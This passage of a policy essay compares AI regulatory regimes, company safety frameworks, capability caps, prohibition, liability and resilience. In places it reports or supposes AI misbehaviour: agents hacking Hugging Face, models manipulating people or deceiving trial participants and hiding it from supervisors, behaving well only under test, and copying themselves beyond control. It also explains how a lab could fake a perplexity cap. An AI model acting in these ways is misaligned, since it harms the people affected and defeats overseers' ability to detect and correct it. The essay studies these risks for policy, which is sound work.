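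4. Add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, for later improvements in the model, and for safeguards that users might get around.
5. Proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, but requires it to show acceptable risk rather than safety. Another recital requires the scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk.

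The weak point of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice is that each company chooses its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can disagree, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the AI Act, but it starts from the company's definitions. It therefore matters a good deal who makes the decision inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who provide independent assurance about it.

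The Code also exempts a company from its security requirements if the company's model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it means that one developer can loosen this step for every competitor with a less capable model by publishing a powerful one, and nobody can undo the release.

### California and New York define a catastrophe

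After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, American state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would count as a systemic risk in Europe but would not be covered by the California law. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

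The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

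New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments modelled on California's SB 53. The amendments adopted SB 53's harm thresholds and removed the prohibition on release. The New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

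Jones's value of $10 million a life would put 50 deaths at $500 million, so the two limits are of the same order of magnitude. But like a bank's value at risk, they only mark where the tail begins. The law counts both an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody as catastrophic, and attaches the same duties to the risk of each.

The words "single incident" exclude the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. If AI agents stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would reach the limit. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left these words out of its definition. The later FRONTIER bill put them back.

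Neither state requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A company that breaks its published framework can face a fine, so companies have a reason to promise little in it. California also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### Federal restrictions without a licensing law

The Trump administration dismissed worries about AI and national security for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces its change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defence.

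In June, a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

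The episode shows that a government can tighten and loosen control over a model within weeks, far faster than the EU can amend a threshold. A regulator facing a sudden danger needs that speed. But developers cannot know what level of capability will lead to a restriction or what evidence will end it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Such a system fails the criteria the European Commission set for precautionary measures in 2000, because outsiders cannot check whether a measure is proportionate or consistent with earlier ones.

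The White House has since added a more predictable step. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI. None is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most on what a developer must show before releasing a model.

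**FRONTIER** is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards.

The July version shows in detail how lawmakers might build steps. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office, any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on the model and disclose safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a public framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization. Because these steps depend on a company's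 size rather than the danger of its models, a small company with a very dangerous model would stay on the lowest step.

The outside assessors would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Read literally, this cost-benefit test is loose. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass with almost a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pass even if it were certain to cause $1 billion in damage, the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm.

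Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof throughout. The bill would also have made this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds, which would have ruled out a repeat of June's export controls for that purpose.

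The July version would let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is a flaw, because as training becomes more efficient, a regulator is more likely to need to lower the threshold than to raise it.

**MONITOR**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would set up a full licensing system under which developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the administration's current practice into law. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

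**SAFE AI** is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

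SAFE AI is also the only one of the three to address the pace of development. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or limit the inputs to their development. This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

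The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which is as long as full-speed development lasts in Gan's scenario.

Two other bills sit at opposite ends of the debate. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would preserve option value with little burden on developers, though it would not help with copies of a model that other people already hold. At the other end, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill that would impose a permanent ban, with no graduated steps.

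### How imminent must the danger be?

Much of the lobbying over these bills concerns when the government may stop a model. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

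The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control within the next two years. A regulator concerned with expected losses would want to act, but a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent. A requirement of imminence suits threats that give some warning and can still be stopped after that warning, but the argument for precaution is mainly about threats that cannot be stopped in this way.

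In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate in September for binding standards set by the government, arguing that transparency would keep falling short without them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set such standards by publishing, within six months, a scale of AI hazard levels with required safeguards for each. The scale would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. This would be graduated regulation by capability, with common steps replacing each company's own.

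### What companies have promised

Many of these laws rely on the companies' own safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring companies to have and publish them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The frameworks consist of *if-then commitments*, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) count it as an advantage that a company can decide what to do without first predicting when the capability will arrive.

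Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a commitment can put precaution into practice. The company applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give serious help to someone making biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Uncertainty was enough to move the model up a step, and evidence of safety could have moved it down again. The safeguards had only a modest downside, since customers still got the model.

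A commitment to stop altogether demands much more of a company. Anthropic's original policy was to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards, but in February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is the countervailing-risk argument, and it may be correct. But the withdrawal means that the top step of the framework no longer binds the company in the circumstances where it would matter most. The Center for AI Safety, which organized a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cited the decision. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

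Mengesha and colleagues identify two further problems: companies set quite different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They conclude that voluntary restraint usually fails under commercial pressure unless a government verifies and enforces the commitments.

### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a joint arrangement under which no lab would have to stop alone. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested a measure called *perplexity*,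 from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, its perplexity is:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

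Suppose a passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that anyone with the model and some text that was not in its training data can calculate, and it has tended to fall steadily as developers trained larger models. It measures the result of training, so a perplexity threshold, unlike a compute threshold, does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient.

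Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This can make it much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A cap on perplexity would restrict the first stage of training but not the second, so a lab that had reached the cap would put its computing power into reinforcement learning. That could add to the danger, because reinforcement learning can also reward a model for cheating.

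A lab under a cap wants its model to look worse, which is easy to fake. It could mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a large vocabulary. This would roughly halve each probability in the example and raise the perplexity from 4 to about 8. The model would still rank the same word first every time, so it would be just as useful. Inspectors with full access to the model could catch this trick if they looked for it.

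Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only trigger, but they don't count against setting limits. A lab could face limits on several measures at once, such as computing power, perplexity, and performance on long tasks, and have to stop when it reached any one of them. The dispute also matters for legislation, because CAISI could not enforce SAFE AI's bounds on capability growth without an agreed way to measure it.

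### Which regimes are precautionary?

The table shows the main regimes as of early December 2026. For FRONTIER, it gives the July version, except that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty | Who must prove what | Can the step be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk tier (from December 2027) | Listed uses, such as hiring | Conformity assessment before sale | Provider: that the system meets the requirements | Yes, if the Commission changes the list |
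| EU systemic-risk rules and Code | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation | Tests, safeguards, incident reports | Developer: that the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, if the developer rebuts the presumption or improves its safeguards |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE (New York, from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports | State: that the developer broke the law | The developer may revise its framework |
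| US federal practice | Not published | Early access for officials, sometimes withdrawal | Developer, in practice, but to no published standard | Yes, within 19 days in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER (bill) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then company size | Reports, audits, outside assessment | Government: that a danger is imminent, before it restricts a model | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR (bill) | An advanced model is ready for release | Government approval | Developer: that the model deserves approval | Each new model needs its own decision |
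| SAFE AI (draft) | Frontier development or use | Government tests and standards, possible limits on pace | Developer: that the model meets the standards | CAISI could adjust its limits |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capability in tests | Stronger safeguards | Company, to itself | Yes, whenever the company chooses |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Agreed limits on capability | Adequate safeguards before passing a limit | Lab: that its safeguards are adequate | The limits would change over time |

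MONITOR comes closest to the strong form, because a model would stay off the market until its developer had satisfied the regulator. SAFE AI, the EU's systemic-risk rules and the OpenAI leaders' proposal also put the burden on the developer, but they require acceptable risk or adequate safeguards rather than proof that no harm will occur. None of them goes as far as Blackwelder's wording. The EU's high-risk tier works in the same way and resembles the older European rules for medicines and pesticides. The EU's outright prohibitions have a different basis. Lawmakers banned social scoring because they thought it wrong, not because scientists were unsure of its effects.

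FRONTIER fits the weak form of the precautionary principle. It would allow officials to act before a catastrophe, but it calls for weighing risks against benefits, and uncertainty alone would not justify a restriction. US federal practice has the same effect as the strong form, although it does not follow the strong form's procedure.

SB 53 and RAISE are essentially disclosure laws, and they mainly reduce institutions' ignorance of AI risks. Passing them before any AI catastrophe was an inexpensive precaution in the weak sense. The laws hold companies to their own published promises, but they do not otherwise require anyone to reduce a danger that the disclosures reveal.

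Most of these regimes specify in much more detail how a developer moves up a step than how it moves down. No AI law yet names an experiment that would justify relaxing a safeguard for a whole class of models, the way experiments justified relaxing safeguards for recombinant DNA. FRONTIER's orders would expire after a set time, regardless of what anyone had learned. The closest thing to a rule for loosening is the Code's requirement that a developer who cannot justify a model improve its safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

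## Would a ban, liability or resilience work better than steps?

Almost all of these regimes let developers approach a danger in stages, on the assumption that somebody will notice it in time to stop. Critics who doubt this want to ban the most powerful AI until scientists know how to control it. Others would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause, or prepare society to withstand it.

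### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are broad agreement among scientists that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

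The proposed ban on superintelligence applies the strong form of the precautionary principle. Development stays illegal until scientists are convinced that superintelligence would be safe, and nobody has to show that it would cause a catastrophe. Scientific consensus is easier to reach than Blackwelder's proof of no harm. The ban also requires public support, which is a separate condition from safety, since the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist trusted.

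The signatories disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Who is right depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions. The prohibition would work like a demanding licence if researchers could establish safety within a few years, but it would be permanent if they never could.

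The main argument for prohibition is that steps only work if a warning comes before the irreversible harm. There might be no warning if a model's abilities jumped past several steps at once, or if a misaligned model behaved well whenever people tested it. Suppose unregulated development carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The remaining risk would be 2% if steps caught the danger in time in 80% of cases, but 7% if they caught it in only 30%. Jones's formula gave a cutoff of about 4% where safer, specialized AI already provides the medical benefits. To keep the risk within that cutoff, steps would have to catch the danger at least 60% of the time.

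A ban on superintelligence would lose fewer benefits than a halt to all AI. The signatories want companies to keep building tools for medicine, energy and education, so we would lose only the benefits that require a superintelligence.

### Would anyone notice the danger?

Some evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their developers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.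 After reading examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly lightweight, since its reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' conclusion still helps the case for prohibition, because limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve.

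Two weeks later, METR looked at an actual trigger, Anthropic's early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. This time METR had seen extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. So even well-informed assessors can be unsure which step a model is on, and outsiders can't check their reasoning.

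Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, they may recognize tests more often, and their abilities may change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that the risk is hard to limit with confidence even a few months ahead.

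But developers can sometimes learn about misalignment before a catastrophe and respond to it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. Cotra reports that both companies slowed some of their training after a wave of such incidents. These incidents are much weaker evidence about systems that are good at hiding what they do.

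Poor tests are a problem for prohibition too. If nobody can measure whether a superintelligence would be safe, scientists cannot reach a well-founded consensus that it would be, and the ban will never end. To stop developers before they build one, officials would also have to set a threshold below superintelligence, using training compute or test results, and graduated rules need the same kind of threshold. If it is too low, it would ban useful models. If it is too high, a developer might build a superintelligence without realizing it.

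### Making developers pay

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rely mainly on lawsuits. Developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability would make them pay. Weil favours *strict* liability, under which a developer owes damages even if it took reasonable care. Under the usual negligence rule, a company can protect itself by following established safety practices, but no established practice makes very capable AI safe. Strict liability gives companies a reason to invent better practices without requiring a regulator to know in advance what those are.

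Ordinary damages stop working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company has $200 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the company's expected payment is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. If it would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion but the expected payment is only $2 billion, because the company would go bankrupt after paying out its assets. An article in Noema points out that a company in this position has no financial reason to care if the possible harm gets larger. After human extinction, no court could award damages and nobody could receive them.

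Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying a system this untrustworthy carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion in expected harm. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million.

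This makes the developer pay for a catastrophe that didn't happen, but the payment in the example is probably too small. An award of $2 billion covers the expected harm only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company's expected payment is $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. An award that large could bankrupt many companies, which brings back the original problem.

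Courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual harm, such as the 200 times in Weil's example. Legislators could change both rules. The jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk would be a harder problem. If one expert witness put the chance at 0.02% and another at 2%, the award could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. That is an advantage, but the jury has it only because the failure has already happened.

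Weil would require companies to carry liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that they face the cost sooner. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or set aside enough money of its own. Weil admits that this is partly advance regulation. In effect, it is graduated regulation in which insurers set the price of each step. But insurers can also go bankrupt, so they have no more reason than developers to worry about losses beyond their own assets.

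Nuclear accident law explicitly allows for this limit. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the layers of cover under the Paris Convention, an international agreement: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from several states jointly. The €1.5 billion total would cover 0.15% of a €1 trillion loss.

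Caps like these made companies willing to build reactors and guaranteed victims some compensation, but they do not deter companies from risking losses above the cap. Weil opposes copying them for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe by other means, while nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. This is a good argument against a cap, but removing the cap would achieve less than it seems to, because bankruptcy would still limit how much a company pays.

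Liability depends on warnings even more than steps do. Weil concedes that liability works badly if near misses are unlikely, since companies could then take catastrophic risks without expecting to pay. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a reply to a critic also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The suggested remedy is to impose the heaviest damages for the kinds of failure most closely tied to catastrophic risk, but courts would then have to know which kinds those are.

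### Preparing to absorb the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject estimates of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should instead build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect governments to have time to do this because organizations adopt new technology slowly, so AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether someone will use it for marketing or for fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and other protections at the receiving end.

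They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies. Society would then depend heavily on those companies, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who used it. The companies, and the officials who chose them, would gain a great deal of power.

The big advantage of resilience over the other policies is that it can be worthwhile even if fears about AI turn out to be wrong. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better protected against any cyberattack, and a country that can make vaccines quickly is better protected against natural pandemics. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction.

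Governments can still prepare for the wrong thing. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with Covid-19. They recommend identifying the abilities a government would need across many scenarios, such as the ability to shut down rented computers to which a model has copied itself. In a small pilot, their own team rated 13 of 65 such abilities. For biological and cyber attacks, existing institutions could already do part of the work. In loss-of-control scenarios, a successful response needed up to 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

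These ratings are preliminary, but they fit the objection that resilience is no help against extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody can recover from either. Resilience works best against harm that leaves people able to respond, such as fraud, cyberattacks and many epidemics. It also takes years to build, and if AI advances faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society may not have those years unless something slows AI down.

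Their concern about power applies to some steps more than others. A duty to publish test results doesn't stop anyone from competing. The export controls of June 2026, which followed no published standard, gave officials far more power. Published criteria and a right to a hearing would reduce that danger, but an expensive licence would still favour the largest companies.

### Would a rival race ahead?

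Bans, steps and liability all face the objection that another country may not adopt them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of two states to explain why each might rush to deploy an extremely capable AI even if both expect to lose by it. The state that deploys first is the leader. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *s*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *sπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

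Here *V* is the value of a safe AI, *π* the probability that the AI is safe, *s* the follower's share of the prize, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *I* the leader's investment. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both, because a catastrophe would hit the follower as hard as the leader. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than:

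*I*/[(1 − 2*s*)*π*]

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, the investment is 1, each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. States will then race for any prize worth more than 1.1. If the prize is 10, the leader can expect to lose 2 and the follower 10, so each would rather lead. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected losses are 92 and 100, and each would still rather lead. Even if the follower kept 30% of the prize, states would race for any prize above 2.8.

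The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. Tan contrasts this with a model from RAND, a research organization, in which the states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The table shows how both conclusions can follow from Tan's payoffs. It gives one state's expected payoff when the two choose at the same time and have an equal chance of being first if both rush.

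| What the states do | Prize worth 10 | Prize worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state deploys, the rival holds back | −2 | 7 |
| This state holds back, the rival deploys | −10 | −10 |
| Both rush | −6 | −1.5 |

If the prize is 10, a state gains nothing by deploying while its rival holds back. It should deploy only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. If the prize is 20, each state does better by deploying whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

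Verification would help in both cases. With a prize of 10, inspectors only need to reassure each state that the other is holding back, but with a prize of 20, they must catch a cheat early enough for the other state to respond. A state that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race worth −1.5 instead of winning 7, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is above about 82%. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent audits.

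Tan warns that good information can also cause a last-minute sprint, because a state that learns its rival is about to win may launch an unsafe system first. The proposed remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which in this example would have to be about 48%. That guarantee seems hard to enforce, because if the winner gained overwhelming power, nobody could force it to share.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race because it would only raise the estimate of *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, which cancels out if the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival might hold back, a disaster that alarms both states could make an agreement possible. For example, if the prize is 20 and both states raise their estimate of *D* from 100 to 200, deploying alone changes from a gain of 7 to a loss of 3, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

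A state or company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 80%, it believes that going first makes a safe outcome 10 percentage points more likely, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the comment better but maintained that Anthropic has more influence on the industry from the frontier.

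The rivalry objection is strongest against a long ban that one country adopts alone. A developer loses much less to its rivals if the steps delay it by less than its lead, which is why Gan's schedule includes a deadline. But foreign inspectors can verify a ban or a temporary pause more easily than a rule about safety research.

### Combining them

Prohibition could be the top step of a graduated system. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not very capable, so the burden of proof could pass to developers at the level where limited capability no longer keeps the risk low. A government would have to justify restrictions below that level, but a developer could not continue above it until outside assessors accepted its evidence of safety. That requirement is close to how Russell describes the superintelligence statement. A legislative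 vote before anyone took the top step would give the public a say.

Liability could reinforce the lower steps, with each step requiring more insurance. The SAFE AI draft already includes liability for models' unintended actions against third parties. For the top step, Tan proposes that developers deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The penalty would then not depend on a court being there after a catastrophe. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice *D*, or 200 in the example, but the formula assumes the developer loses it only if the AI proves unsafe. If an uncertified developer always lost the deposit, 20 would be enough. A government could require such deposits from companies, but not from a rival state.

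Resilience would let the regulator be less strict. In the earlier example of Kaivanto's cutoff, a regulator who thought a missed harm was 100 times as bad as a false alarm would restrict 97% of harmless systems. If better defences made a missed harm only nine times as bad, the regulator would restrict 31% of them. More harmful systems would get through, but each would do much less damage. Resilience works only for harms that people can survive, so it is a reason to relax the lower steps but not the top one.

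Some of these policies interfere with each other. Large damages for near misses give a company a reason to hide incidents that a regulator needs to know about. Legislators could set the penalty for concealment much higher than the damages for a promptly reported incident. Giving powerful models to the people who defend hospitals and power grids improves resilience, but the top steps require developers to keep the weights secure. Developers can do both by keeping the models on their own servers and giving vetted defenders early access, but those defenders will then depend on a few companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear.
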